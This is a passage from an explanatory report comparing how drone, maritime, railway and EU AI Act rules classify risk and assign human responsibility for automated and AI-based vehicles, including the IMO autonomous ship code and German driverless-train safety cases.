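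For each level, Bloch-Hansen and colleagues also assess the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator, which is more than the SAE levels for cars cover. Under their scheme, a drone could be fully automated in keeping its height and manual in choosing where to land, whereas EASA's AI levels would give a learned system one level for all its tasks.

None of SORA's ten steps uses these levels. A regulator who wants to know how much a drone's pilot can still do has to assess that separately.

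### Can SORA work for an AI pilot?

One European rule depends on who or what is flying the drone. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) describes an automatic drone as one that follows a route set by the operator, with a pilot who must take over when something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone uses AI to handle such events without a pilot. Autonomous drones may not fly in the open category, because its checks on technical requirements are not strict enough for them, but they may fly in the specific and certified categories.

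Under this definition, an autonomous drone has to cope with "all kinds of unforeseen and unpredictable emergency situations". A drone whose network handles most surprises and calls a pilot for the rest fits neither description well.

In the specific category, the risk class ignores who or what is flying the drone. This is an advantage because a class based on consequences applies to a neural network as well as to a person. Engineers can also test how often the drone loses control without understanding the network. EASA lets operators earn a higher SAIL through experience. An operator with a SAIL II authorisation for areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre could fly 3,000 hours without losing control, then move to SAIL III and areas with up to 5,000, if nothing else changes.

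Learned software makes the last condition hard to meet. The operator has to show that any change to the drone leaves the earlier evidence valid, and retraining the network is such a change. A company with one drone that flies ten hours a day would need 300 days to repeat the 3,000 hours. A fleet of 50 would need six days, but might fly in only one kind of weather in that time. The operator also has to show that the busier area brings no new hazards, or deal with any it does bring, which is difficult when nobody knows exactly which features of the landscape the network relies on.

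At SAIL I, the objectives on crew training, coordination and fitness achieve little if no person can intervene, and the objective on safe design does not yet apply. This gap is less serious because the scheme already allows for a poor pilot and relies on there being very few people below. The 30 test hours are only enough to support a rate below one loss of control in ten hours.

The objectives do not mention training data or learned software. This gap matters more from SAIL IV upwards, where flight tests are no longer enough and the evidence has to come from the design. Some of the wording also suits conventional equipment better than learned software. In a note on the strictest grade of containment, EASA defines a failure as something that stops a part from working as intended, and excludes errors. By this definition, a network that mistakes a greenhouse roof for a landing pad has not failed.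 A separate requirement, for medium and high containment, covers software whose development errors could take the drone beyond the buffer. Such software must be developed to a standard that the authority recognises, and the authority decides which standard would be adequate for a neural network.

A designer can avoid part of this problem by fitting a conventional, independent system that ends the flight when the drone leaves its area, so that the safety of people outside does not have to depend on the network. This system does not protect people inside the area, so an AI pilot over a dense suburb would still need evidence of its own reliability, and SORA does not explain how to produce it.

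## The IMO code for autonomous ships: a master who stays responsible from anywhere

European drone rules accept that the pilot of a highly automated drone may be unable to intervene, and they make the operator responsible for safety. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates international shipping, has instead kept a human master (a captain) for every ship covered by its new code for autonomous ships. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, even from an office ashore.

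### Four degrees of autonomy

In 2018 IMO began to review how its treaties could apply to maritime autonomous surface ships. IMO (2018) defined these as ships that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". For the review, it sorted them into four degrees:

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the crew, with automated processes and decision support | yes |
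| 2 | people at another location | yes, able to take over |
| 3 | people at another location | no |
| 4 | the ship's own operating system | not specified |

Degree 1 covers a good deal of ordinary shipping, such as a vessel whose autopilot holds a course while an officer keeps watch.

The degrees depend on both where the people are and who makes the decisions. If software kept a ship clear of other vessels while engineers aboard looked after the engines, the ship would be at degree 4 for navigation and degree 1 for machinery. IMO acknowledged at the time that a ship might operate at more than one degree during a single voyage.

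When the review ended in 2021, IMO proposed a new code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". The four degrees do not appear in the finished code, which is Annex 16 of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), although the news site gCaptain still describes it as covering them. The Code does not explain the omission. The most likely reason is that it deals with ships function by function and applies even if only one function is autonomous and a crew performs the rest, so a label for the whole ship would serve little purpose.

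### Modes of operation

In place of the degrees, the Code has "modes of operation". For each phase of a voyage, the owner records which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, whether a person or software performs them, who supervises, and where each of them is. The entries for a container ship with a small crew might look like this:

| Voyage phase | Function | Performed by | Supervised by |
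|---|---|---|---|
| leaving port | avoiding collisions | officer on the bridge | master aboard |
| leaving port | monitoring the engines | software | remote operator ashore |
| open sea | avoiding collisions | software | officer on the bridge |
| open sea | monitoring the engines | software | remote operator ashore |

This ship has features of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The Code also divides navigation into planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Each of these tasks can have its own mode. The Code's definition of a "control action" uses the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

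The record describes the ship much better than a degree would, but it is less convenient. A harbour master told that a degree 3 ship was arriving would have known at once that nobody was aboard to handle the ropes. Now the harbour master has to consult the ship's papers.

### Which ships the Code covers

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July. It is not binding, and it uses "should" where a treaty would use "shall". The provisions become requirements for a ship only if its flag state, the country that registers it, applies them.

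The Code supplements SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and covers cargo ships to which the treaty's first chapter applies. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the lower limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover warships or high-speed cargo craft, and IMO has postponed a decision on passenger ships.

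The Code applies to a ship only if its technology augments or replaces functions that the crew aboard would otherwise perform, and the flag state decides that existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for that technology.

The *Yara Birkeland*, one of the best-known autonomous ships, falls outside the Code because it sails between Norwegian ports and SOLAS mainly governs international voyages. The fertiliser company Yara put the battery-powered container ship into service in 2022 with a crew aboard, and planned to remove the crew after two years of trials. Norway's own rules determine when the crew may leave.

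### Goals instead of prescriptions

The Code's third part is goal-based. Each chapter has a goal, the functional requirements for reaching it and, in most cases, "expected performances" that would satisfy those requirements. The goal of the navigation chapter is safe navigation, and one of its requirements is that people can override the navigation system from wherever they control the ship. The expected performance is an override that is simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and immediate. The designer can choose a lever, a button or something else.

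The Code's overall benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. This resembles the "careful and competent driver" standard for cars and is just as hard to measure, because the Code gives no accident rate for conventional ships.

To get approval, the owner or builder first submits a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its functions, limits and crew, and any control centre ashore. A risk assessment follows, along with a summary of which tasks people and machines perform, a list of departures from existing rules, and a plan for testing. Simulation can support the tests but cannot replace trials of the full-size ship.

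The risk assessment may deal with the whole ship or with individual functions, as long as it considers how the functions affect one another. It has to cover failures of individual parts, cyberattacks, fires, and hazards that arise when correctly working parts interact. Designers should remove hazards where they can and otherwise add independent layers of protection, with more layers where the risk is higher.

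The Code has no risk classes. It lists several methods, including IEC 61508, the standard from which the car standard ISO 26262 was adapted, but leaves the form of the result to the applicant and the flag state. Two flag states could therefore demand quite different amounts of evidence for the same ship, and shipowners can choose where to register. The ASIL table for cars is also imprecise, but a carmaker cannot choose a more lenient one.

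### Learned software at sea

IMO's announcement of the Code, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), describes the ships as "AI-enabled", but the Code is technology-neutral and has one set of principles for all software. Some of these seem to be written for machine-learning systems, such as those requiring that software be free of unintended bias and that staff be able to audit its data sources.

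The most demanding principle is that software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes". Taken strictly, this would rule out a neural network that recognises fishing boats in camera images, for the same reason that the airline pilots' demands would rule out most networks in cockpits. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, suggests a looser reading, in which nobody has to reconstruct every step of the computation if the person in charge can judge whether an output is reliable in the current conditions. That is more workable, but it still requires the network to indicate reliably when it is outside the conditions in which its output can be trusted.

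Software updates can also trigger a new survey of the ship, and any change to the software requires re-evaluating the concept of operations. Retraining the network that recognises fishing boats would presumably count as a change. The Code does not specify how much of the earlier testing would remain valid.

### When the ship leaves its limits

Each automated feature in a car has an operational design domain. The Code uses the same term for a ship's individual systems and adds an "operational envelope" for the ship as a whole. Suppose a ship's cameras can recognise small boats only in clear weather, and fog comes in. The cameras are outside their domain. If the ship can still navigate safely at a lower speed by radar, it remains within its envelope, in what the Code calls a degraded state. If the radar then fails too, the ship leaves its envelope and has to enter a fallback state, the Code's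 version of a safe state. If the ship cannot stay in any of its planned fallback states, contingency plans apply.

The Code does not prescribe what a fallback state should be, which makes sense because stopping often does not make a ship safe. A large ship may need more than a mile to stop. It then drifts with the wind and current, and in deep water its anchor will not reach the bottom. In a storm, it may be safer to keep the engines running and the bow towards the waves. Near a coast, anchoring may be best, and under the Code the anchor should then work remotely or automatically. Designers have to define each fallback state in advance, assess its risks and make sure it can be tested. If the risk assessment shows a need for it, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time.

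### Remote operations centres

A remote operations centre is any place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. It needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by a company that checks ships against technical standards, the ships' flag states issue these certificates. A centre that operates ships registered in five countries therefore answers to five administrations, each of which must also approve its plan for dividing up the watches. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the original approval may need to be reviewed.

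Remote operators need at least the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training requires, plus training in remote work. The Code lets a flag state treat the operators' centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the usual watchkeeping rules can apply there. According to IMO's account of the debate, one delegation thought there was too little experience with such centres to decide this.

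Only one location may control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre must show which one it is, so that two people don't each believe the other is steering.

The connection between ship and shore should keep its full capacity after any single failure, for instance by using two satellite services. If capacity still falls, the most important data goes first, so an alarm would go before routine engine readings. The ship has to monitor the connection and enter a fallback state when necessary. If attackers compromise the control centre, staff should be able to disconnect it, and the ship should wait in a fallback state or be handed over to another control location.

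A single-failure rule does not protect against jamming that blocks both satellite services at once. The ship then depends on its own software, and its supervisors cannot see what it is doing or correct it.

### The master's responsibility

Several masters may take turns on one voyage, but a ship has only one master at a time. A new master should have enough time to learn the situation before taking over. The master approves the voyage plan, receives the alerts, and should have the means to intervene when necessary.

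The master may be aboard or in a remote operations centre, but should be aboard if there are "crew or persons" on the ship. If Norway applied this rule to the *Yara Birkeland*, the master could not move ashore while even one engineer remained on board. An owner who reduces the crew would therefore save some wages but still need a master on the ship.

Taken literally, the rule also covers a technician who boards to repair a sensor and a harbour pilot who guides the ship in. It applies to people rescued from the sea by a ship with no one aboard, too. For them, the search and rescue chapter calls only for shelter, information and a way to talk to the centre. IMO may have meant the rule only for people who work or travel on the ship, but the text does not contain that limit.

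### The case for keeping a master

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each state to put its ships in the charge of suitably qualified masters and officers, and to oblige those masters to help people in danger at sea. If a ship had no master, nobody would hold the master's duties until governments rewrote the convention.

A second reason is that a master can resist commercial pressure. Masters have traditionally had the final say on safety, even against the company that employs them, and the Code asks companies to preserve this "overriding authority". A master ashore can still refuse to send a ship into a storm just to meet a delivery date. In Britain, the licensed operator of a driverless car can be a company, which would need someone else to resist its commercial interests.

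Supervising from a distance also extends the way masters already command conventional ships. The master sleeps while an officer keeps watch, but is still responsible for having trained the officer, left clear orders and come to the bridge when called.

There is also usually more time to take over at sea than on the road. Two ships approaching head-on at 20 knots each from six nautical miles apart meet after nine minutes. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed almost 26 seconds to take over, which would leave ample time. The margin is much smaller in a harbour approach, where two ships half a nautical mile apart, each moving at 10 knots, meet in 90 seconds.

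### Responsibility without the means

The comparison with a sleeping master has limits. An officer on watch can explain what worries them about an approaching ship, and a master aboard can go and look out from the bridge. A remote master depends on sensors, software and a connection that other people designed. Neves da Luz therefore sees the main danger as a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for a ship without the information, time, authority or means to control it.

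Neves da Luz sets out four separate conditions for a remote master to have real control of a ship, and a failure of any one of them can leave the master responsible in name only. For example, a remote master may be supervising a ship in a busy strait when the collision-avoidance software begins a turn to the left, where the master sees a fishing boat that the software may have missed. To prevent an accident, the master has to know why the ship is turning, and has to know it before the turn becomes irreversible. The master also needs clear authority over the remote operator at the controls, who may work for a separate company that runs the remote control centre. Afterwards, investigators need a record that shows whether the master could have acted in time.

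The Code addresses all four. Crews and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it, with "ample time" to do so. Lines of authority should be clear, and the ship should store its data for at least 30 days. But the Code sets no maximum for the delay on the connection or for the number of ships one master may be responsible for, and it allows for workstations that show alerts from several ships. One master could therefore be responsible for a ship in the strait and another on fire at the same time.

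The Code also does not reduce the master's responsibility when these conditions fail. If a ship loses its connection, its master has no immunity like the one British law will give the user of a self-driving car. It is reasonable to hold the master responsible for earlier decisions, such as approving a route through an area with poor coverage, but "at all times" covers more than those decisions. Without an exception for events the master cannot influence, the master could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

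Working from a late draft, Friedman (2026) objects in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the Code contradicts itself. It defines autonomous systems as those that act without human intervention, then requires human oversight of them. This seems less serious than the capability gap, because software can choose a course by itself while a person remains able to change it. Friedman is right, however, that the Code does not allow a ship that nobody supervises, so it would exclude the maritime equivalent of EASA's Level 3B.

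The duty to rescue is probably the hardest test of a remote master's responsibility. If three people in a life raft call for help and the nearest ship has no crew, its master must still do whatever can reasonably be expected. Steering towards the raft is easy, but the people in it may be too cold or badly hurt to climb a ladder. The Code calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew and a plan specific to the ship. Neves da Luz points out that appointing a master does not make a rescue possible if the designers have not provided for it.

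### Who pays, and which state is in control

The Code covers operational responsibility but not liability. During the debate, one state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability (which requires no proof of fault) for ships with higher levels of autonomy, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability. IMO's Legal Committee has its own programme for autonomous ships. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the committee's earlier review found that the conventions it oversees could accommodate such ships without major changes, though some might need new interpretations or amendments.

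The Code covers software makers only in general terms. Those who develop, deploy or operate software should have ways to ensure accountability, and the software should be traceable to them. This would help investigators find the company that trained a faulty detector, but it would not determine how much that company owes, or whether the shipowner has to pay first and recover the money later, as a British car insurer does. National courts will have to decide those questions, and several could be involved if a ship registered in one country and run from a centre in a second sinks a fishing boat off a third.

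The law of the sea requires flag states to "effectively exercise" jurisdiction and control over their ships. Moving the master ashore, perhaps to another country, makes this harder because the flag state's inspectors have no automatic right to enter an office abroad. The Code's certificates and surveys give the flag state a way to check the centre, and it can withdraw approval if the centre refuses to be checked. But Neves da Luz notes that a non-binding code cannot simply count as the "generally accepted" international rules that flag states must follow.

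Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a coastal state's territorial waters, and Friedman asks whether a ship whose sensors unintentionally collect sensitive information would lose that right. Friedman also notes that the law of the sea defines pollution as something people introduce into the sea, so a spill caused by software might not qualify as pollution. That worry seems overstated, since people still own the ship, load its fuel and send it to sea.

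### The road to a binding code

The binding version would become a new chapter of SOLAS. IMO plans to start developing it in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that the schedule was ambitious but kept the 2030 target, which it may revisit.

Until then, governments and companies are to report what they learn from using the voluntary Code, in an "experience-building phase". The working group ran out of time in May to draft a framework for this phase, so the committee postponed the task to its December 2026 meeting. According to DNV, IMO does not have to complete the phase before adopting the binding code. If autonomous ships enter service slowly, the rules could become binding before there is much experience to base them on.

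There are still few such ships. Japan told the committee about trials in its MEGURI 2040 project with four vessels and two remote operations centres. Under the statistical rule for failure-free tests, 95 per cent confidence that the rate of serious accidents is below one in 100 ship-years requires 300 ship-years without one, which would take four ships 75 years. Neves da Luz therefore wants the phase to examine near misses, failed attempts to intervene, handovers between centres, weak connections and simultaneous alerts from several ships. Such events can show within a few years whether a master ashore can take control in practice.

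## Railways: grades of automation and numerical safety targets

Metros have carried passengers with no driver, and in many cases no crew at all, for more than 30 years without AI, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*. Railways use one scale for how tasks are divided between staff and automation, and a separate numerical scale for how rarely equipment may fail dangerously.

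### Who does what at each grade

The grades of automation (GoA) run from 0 to 4. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from the UK's rail regulator, reproduces the allocation of functions from the standard for automated urban railways. In shortened form:

| Grade | Starts the train | Controls speed and stops | Prevents collisions with people and objects | Handles the doors | Acts in an emergency |
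|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, on sight | driver | driver | driver | driver | driver |
| 1, manual | driver | driver | driver | driver | driver |
| 2, semi-automated | driver | system | driver | driver | driver |
| 3, driverless | attendant or system | system | system | attendant or system | attendant |
| 4, unattended | system | system | system | system | system, control-room staff or both |

A tram driver at grade of automation (GoA) 0 keeps a safe distance by eye, while from GoA 1 upwards signalling systems keep trains apart and help to enforce the speed limit.

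At GoA 2 the driver starts the train and then mostly watches an uneventful track, the kind of work that Fitts and his colleagues thought people did badly. At GoA 3 nobody has to watch the track. The attendant may be checking tickets elsewhere on the train, so they are not a fallback user like the one in a Level 3 car. A train can usually stop where it is and wait for someone to reach the controls, so nobody has to take over at speed.

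*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) equates GoA 4 with SAE Level 5. Level 4 seems closer, because driverless trains run only on lines equipped for them.

### Why metros did not need AI

The standard requires the system to prevent collisions with people, and a wall can meet this requirement even if the system cannot detect them. Most driverless metros run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, where there are normally no people on the track. The signalling tracks every train and lets each one move only as far as the line ahead is clear.

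Under the Office of Rail and Road's guidance, an unattended train may leave a platform only if no alarm is outstanding and all train doors and any platform barriers are closed, locked and free of obstruction. Nothing may be caught between the barriers and the train. If a sensor detects an obstacle while the train is pulling out, the train must brake and alert the control room. A switch or simple sensor can check each of these conditions, so no software has to judge what a shape on the track might be.

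The software that drives the train also has very little responsibility for safety. EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), written by a group of railways for European main lines, describes automatic driving as "not a safety critical system". A separate system, the European Train Control System (ETCS), supervises speed and distance and brakes the train if the driving software gets either wrong. In principle, a learned program could decide when to accelerate and coast, because ETCS would still enforce the limits.

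Drivers also do things that no allocation table lists. The Office of Rail and Road mentions noticing track defects and bad weather, and dealing with passengers' behaviour. An operator that removes the driver needs cameras, sensors or control-room staff to do these tasks at least as well as before. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, was designed to run without a driver but corresponds to GoA 3. Glasgow's Victorian Subway is adding platform barriers, new signalling and trains that could run unattended.

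Rio Tinto's own railway in the Pilbara, Western Australia, relies on distance rather than walls to keep trains away from people. Driverless deliveries began there in 2018, and a train with about 28,000 tonnes of ore may travel hundreds of kilometres through nearly empty country. Staff in Perth, some 1,500 kilometres away, supervise the trains, and cameras cover the public level crossings. A loaded train takes so long to stop that a camera on the locomotive would often see an obstacle too late. As with a drone over farmland, safety depends largely on how few people are nearby. Remoteness does not prevent collisions between the railway's own vehicles. In May 2024 a driverless train ran into stationary wagons and derailed, though nobody was hurt.

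### Hazard rates and integrity levels

The grades of automation, like the SAE levels, do not measure danger. Engineers limit danger by setting a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a function may fail dangerously. They group these rates into safety integrity levels (SILs), of which 4 is the strictest. The EU Agency for Railways' *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2017) reproduces the table of rates and levels from a 2003 European standard that has newer editions. The last column below applies the rates to a fleet of 500 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, or 2.5 million hours in total.

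| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Expected in the fleet, for one function |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | one every 40 to 400 years |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | one every 4 to 40 years |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | one every 4 years to 2.5 a year |
| 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 to 25 a year |

EU law sets two of these rates as design targets for electronic systems. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), as amended in 2015, a function may fail at most once in a billion operating hours if its failure alone could cause an accident that typically affects many people and kills several. The limit is once in 10 million hours if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. These targets correspond to SIL 4 and SIL 2, respectively.

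In the fleet of 500 trains, a function that just meets the stricter target fails dangerously about once in 400 years. The target applies to each function separately, so if every train had 40 such functions, one of them would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet about every ten years.

Jovicic notes that derailments are usually less serious than the worst plausible case. Engineers may not lower the class for that reason, because the class has to reflect what could credibly happen.

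Railway safety analysts may count on a safeguard outside the system, called a barrier, and then accept a higher failure rate for the system itself. The conditions are stricter than those for counting on a car driver under ISO 26262. An action by staff or passengers counts only if a written procedure requires it, even if people would probably do it anyway. Somebody must also be responsible for the barrier and check that it works as well as the analysis assumed.

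One of Jovicic's examples is a detector for overheated axle bearings, which can derail a train. Jovicic assumes that a bearing overheats once in 100,000 hours and that staff test the detector every 300 hours, so a broken detector goes unnoticed for 150 hours on average. If the detector breaks six times in 10 million hours, it is out of action 0.009 per cent of the time, and the chance of a bearing overheating while it is out of action is just under one in a billion per hour. With two independent detectors, each may break about 100 times as often for the same risk. The two must then use different technologies or come from different suppliers or manufacturing batches, so that one disturbance does not disable both.

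These figures cover only random hardware failures. Like aviation authorities, railway engineers do not quantify design errors, and they use the SIL to decide which development methods they must follow. A neural network's mistakes usually involve no hardware failure, so the figures do not cover them, and the required methods largely do not either. Zeller and Schnitzer report that the existing railway standards do not deal with developing and assuring learned models, apart from an annex to a 2023 software standard that describes the difficulties in general terms.

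### What changes on an open line

Trains on main lines can meet cars stalled on level crossings, fallen trees and people taking short cuts across the rails. Fencing the tracks would not be economic, according to *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023), so driverless trains on these lines need AI to perceive their surroundings. EUG has agreed requirements only for grades of automation (GoA) 1 and 2, and includes those for GoA 3 and 4 for information.

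A train cannot steer around obstacles, and its steel wheels grip the rails poorly. Braking at 0.7 m/s², it needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop from 160 km/h and about 90 metres from 40 km/h. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight* (2023) points out that the camera system must also work out whether an object is on the train's own track. A person standing beside the next track is usually no reason for an emergency stop.

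*Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how train drivers judge the risk of a collision, distinguishes between detecting an object, recognising it as a person, and identifying that person as, say, a worker in a safety vest. Current research on AI for trains focuses mostly on these steps. A driver also guesses what the person will do next, and may sound the horn at a worker who has seen the train but brake for a child who has not.

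A system that stops whenever it is unsure can be safe but useless. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train* (2024) simulates a train that reads signals with a learned detector. Without additional checks, the train was safe in every run because it kept stopping for stop signals that did not exist, and it made no progress. The paper then adds a rule that stops the train if the detector finds no signal at a known signal position. With this rule, only 63 to 83 per cent of runs were safe, depending on how it was combined with a second checker. The train could still run past a stop signal that the detector missed.

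### The human driver as the yardstick

The EU regulation known as the common safety method applies to significant changes to the railway and offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. The company proposing the change can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one that has proved safe in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. The numerical design targets apply only when the company estimates the risk explicitly.

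No established code of practice covers AI that detects obstacles. The fleet of 500 trains would need about 1,200 years of failure-free testing to show that the AI meets the stricter numerical target. The remaining option is comparison, most obviously with a human driver.

Tagiew and Balaji, working at a research centre of Germany's Federal Railway Authority, take this approach in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025). Few measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles had been published, so they released 711 from controlled experiments. They recorded the drivers' reaction time and distance from the obstacle while varying the train's speed, the obstacle's size and colour contrast, and the train protection system.

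This gives railways a benchmark based on real drivers, whereas the UN car rules use an imaginary careful one. The benchmark may also be stricter than drivers' performance in ordinary service, because people in an obstacle experiment are likely to be looking for obstacles. The comparison is valid only for the functions the AI replaces. Matching drivers at spotting a fallen tree does not show that the system would detect a damaged rail, so the company needs other evidence for that.

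### Germany's attempts at a safety case

The safe.trAIn project in Germany tried to work out how a company could prove that learned obstacle detection is safe enough for a driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer, who work for Siemens, describe how the team listed 22 concerns specific to AI, such as wrong labels in the training data or a model that is too easily disturbed. For each concern, the team set goals for this train, turned them into checkable requirements, and chose tests or countermeasures to provide the evidence. Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute that took part, reports in *Safe.trAIn* that the team then arranged the evidence in a diagram linking each claim to its support.

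One component was a detector that marks which parts of a camera image show the track. The concern "lack of robustness" might become the goal that the detector still finds the track in fog, then a limit on how much of the track it may miss in foggy images, and finally a test on such images. Experts have to set the limit by judgement because, as Zeller and Schnitzer concede, the effect of a single concern on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. ISO/PAS 8800 for cars has the same weakness.

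The team found suitable methods or documentation for 17 of the 22 concerns. It could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four others:

- **Synthetic data:** simulated images differ from real ones, and nobody had shown convincingly that the difference does no harm.
- **Corner cases:** the team lacked a reliable way to find the rare situations in which the model might fail, or to notice in service that it had met an unfamiliar one.
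- **Uncertainty:** the project did not work on this.
- **Changing data:** methods exist for noticing that conditions have drifted away from the training data, but the team had not applied them to the train.

The first two concerns make each other worse. Real pictures of people in front of moving trains are scarce, so developers need simulated ones for the rare cases that matter most. The team dismissed its last concern, that the obstacles might change, reasoning that humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. But other obstacles can change. Electric scooters, for example, were rare when many of today's trains entered service.

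The driverless system in safe.trAIn was a design that the team checked in a virtual test field, according to *safe train*, a page by the German standards institute DIN. Fraunhofer IKS adds that German inspection companies made a conceptual assessment, which is not an approval.

A second German project, AutomatedTrain, put equipment on real trains but gave them a much easier task. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) reports that a Siemens train at a test centre drove itself from a siding to a platform at no more than 40 km/h and could respond to obstacles by sounding its horn or braking. On the Stuttgart suburban network, another train carried obstacle detection in shadow mode, where the system observes but controls nothing. Moving empty trains slowly in and out of sidings is a sensible place to start because the stopping distance of about 90 metres is well within a camera's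 range.

Engineers could also try to reach a demanding target with two separate detection channels, as in the study of driverless freight trains. If each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if a tenth of the mistakes are shared, both miss about one in 10,000. As the rule for bearing detectors suggests, engineers could reduce shared mistakes by giving each channel different sensors and training data.

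### Who answers for a driverless train

The common safety method puts one party, the "proposer", in charge of the risk assessment. For a new driverless regional service, the proposer would often be the train operator, but it can also be a manufacturer or the infrastructure manager, which runs the track and signals. The proposer decides whether the change is significant, chooses how to show that the risk is acceptable, and signs a declaration that every identified hazard is under control. It must also make sure its suppliers manage the risks they introduce.

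Suppose the train's cameras cannot see far enough around one bend, and the operator relies on a fence there. The supplier has to show that the cameras work as specified everywhere else. If the infrastructure manager agrees to take on the hazard at the bend, it becomes responsible for the fence, and a shared hazard record names it as responsible. The record stays in use after the train enters service, so if the fence falls down and nobody repairs it, investigators can see whose task that was.

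The regulation also forbids the proposer from giving any party a safety requirement beyond its "responsibility and domain of control". The IMO code has no rule this direct for a ship's master. But the railway rule protects the organisations that take part in the assessment, so a control room employee who watches twelve trains at once still depends on the employer to keep the job manageable.

An independent assessment body checks how the proposer applied the process and the results. It may not dictate which of the three methods the proposer uses. In many cases the proposer appoints the assessor, which can even belong to the proposer's own organisation if it meets the independence criteria. The national safety authority may not demand more checks or analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. These limits save companies from repeating the same assessment in every country,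 but they are harder to justify for a neural network, because the assessor has little experience to go on and the authority may suspect a problem without being able to demonstrate it. National law continues to govern liability.

### Regulators and AI

Britain's Office of Rail and Road launched an action plan on AI in May 2026. Railway News' *ORR Launches Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026 UK Rail* (2026) reports six actions, including a digital safety strategy, new guidance on existing rail safety regulations and support for controlled trials. The regulator aimed to complete them by the end of September and does not plan separate legislation for AI. Ireland's rail regulator already oversees AI in cableways under the EU AI Act, which sets its own risk categories, and is preparing for a possible extension of that role to railways, according to CRR's *Artificial Intelligence*.

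## The EU AI Act and the UN vehicle forum: should AI itself have a risk class?

The safety classes for railway equipment, car electronics and drone flights apply whether or not the equipment contains AI. The *EU AI Act* (2024) instead classes AI systems themselves, according to their purpose, and covers almost every sector, from recruitment to lifts. UN experts have discussed since 2021 whether AI in road vehicles needs its own rules, but so far they have not given it a class.

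### Two routes into the high-risk class

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, sets requirements for others that it calls high-risk, and leaves most of the rest alone. Legislators decided in advance which kinds of system are high-risk and described them in the law. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, the same idea as R = P × S, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's guidelines give a method for calculating it.

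An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require someone other than the maker to assess the product. Annex I includes laws on lifts, toys, medical devices, cars, trains and marine equipment. An AI system can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use. Those uses include serving as a safety component in road traffic management and, in some cases, allocating tasks to workers.

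The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it.

A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of both. A system that monitors a train's speed limits and prevents collisions has a safety purpose. A lane-assistance system may only be meant to make driving more pleasant, but it qualifies because a failure could steer the car into a collision.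 Software that recommends music in a toy meets neither condition.

The Act's high-risk class has no grades. It covers both lane centring with an attentive driver and the steering of a driverless car, although Becker and colleagues rated too little steering ASIL B for lane centring and ASIL D for the driverless car. The European Commission says the Act "builds on the sectoral risk classification of regulated products", so it was not meant to replace such ratings.

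### The exception for transport

For vehicles, the split between Sections A and B of Annex I matters more than the high-risk label. The Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B lists the main transport laws. Under Article 2(2), an AI safety component in a product covered by Section B is still high-risk, but almost none of the Act's duties apply to its maker.

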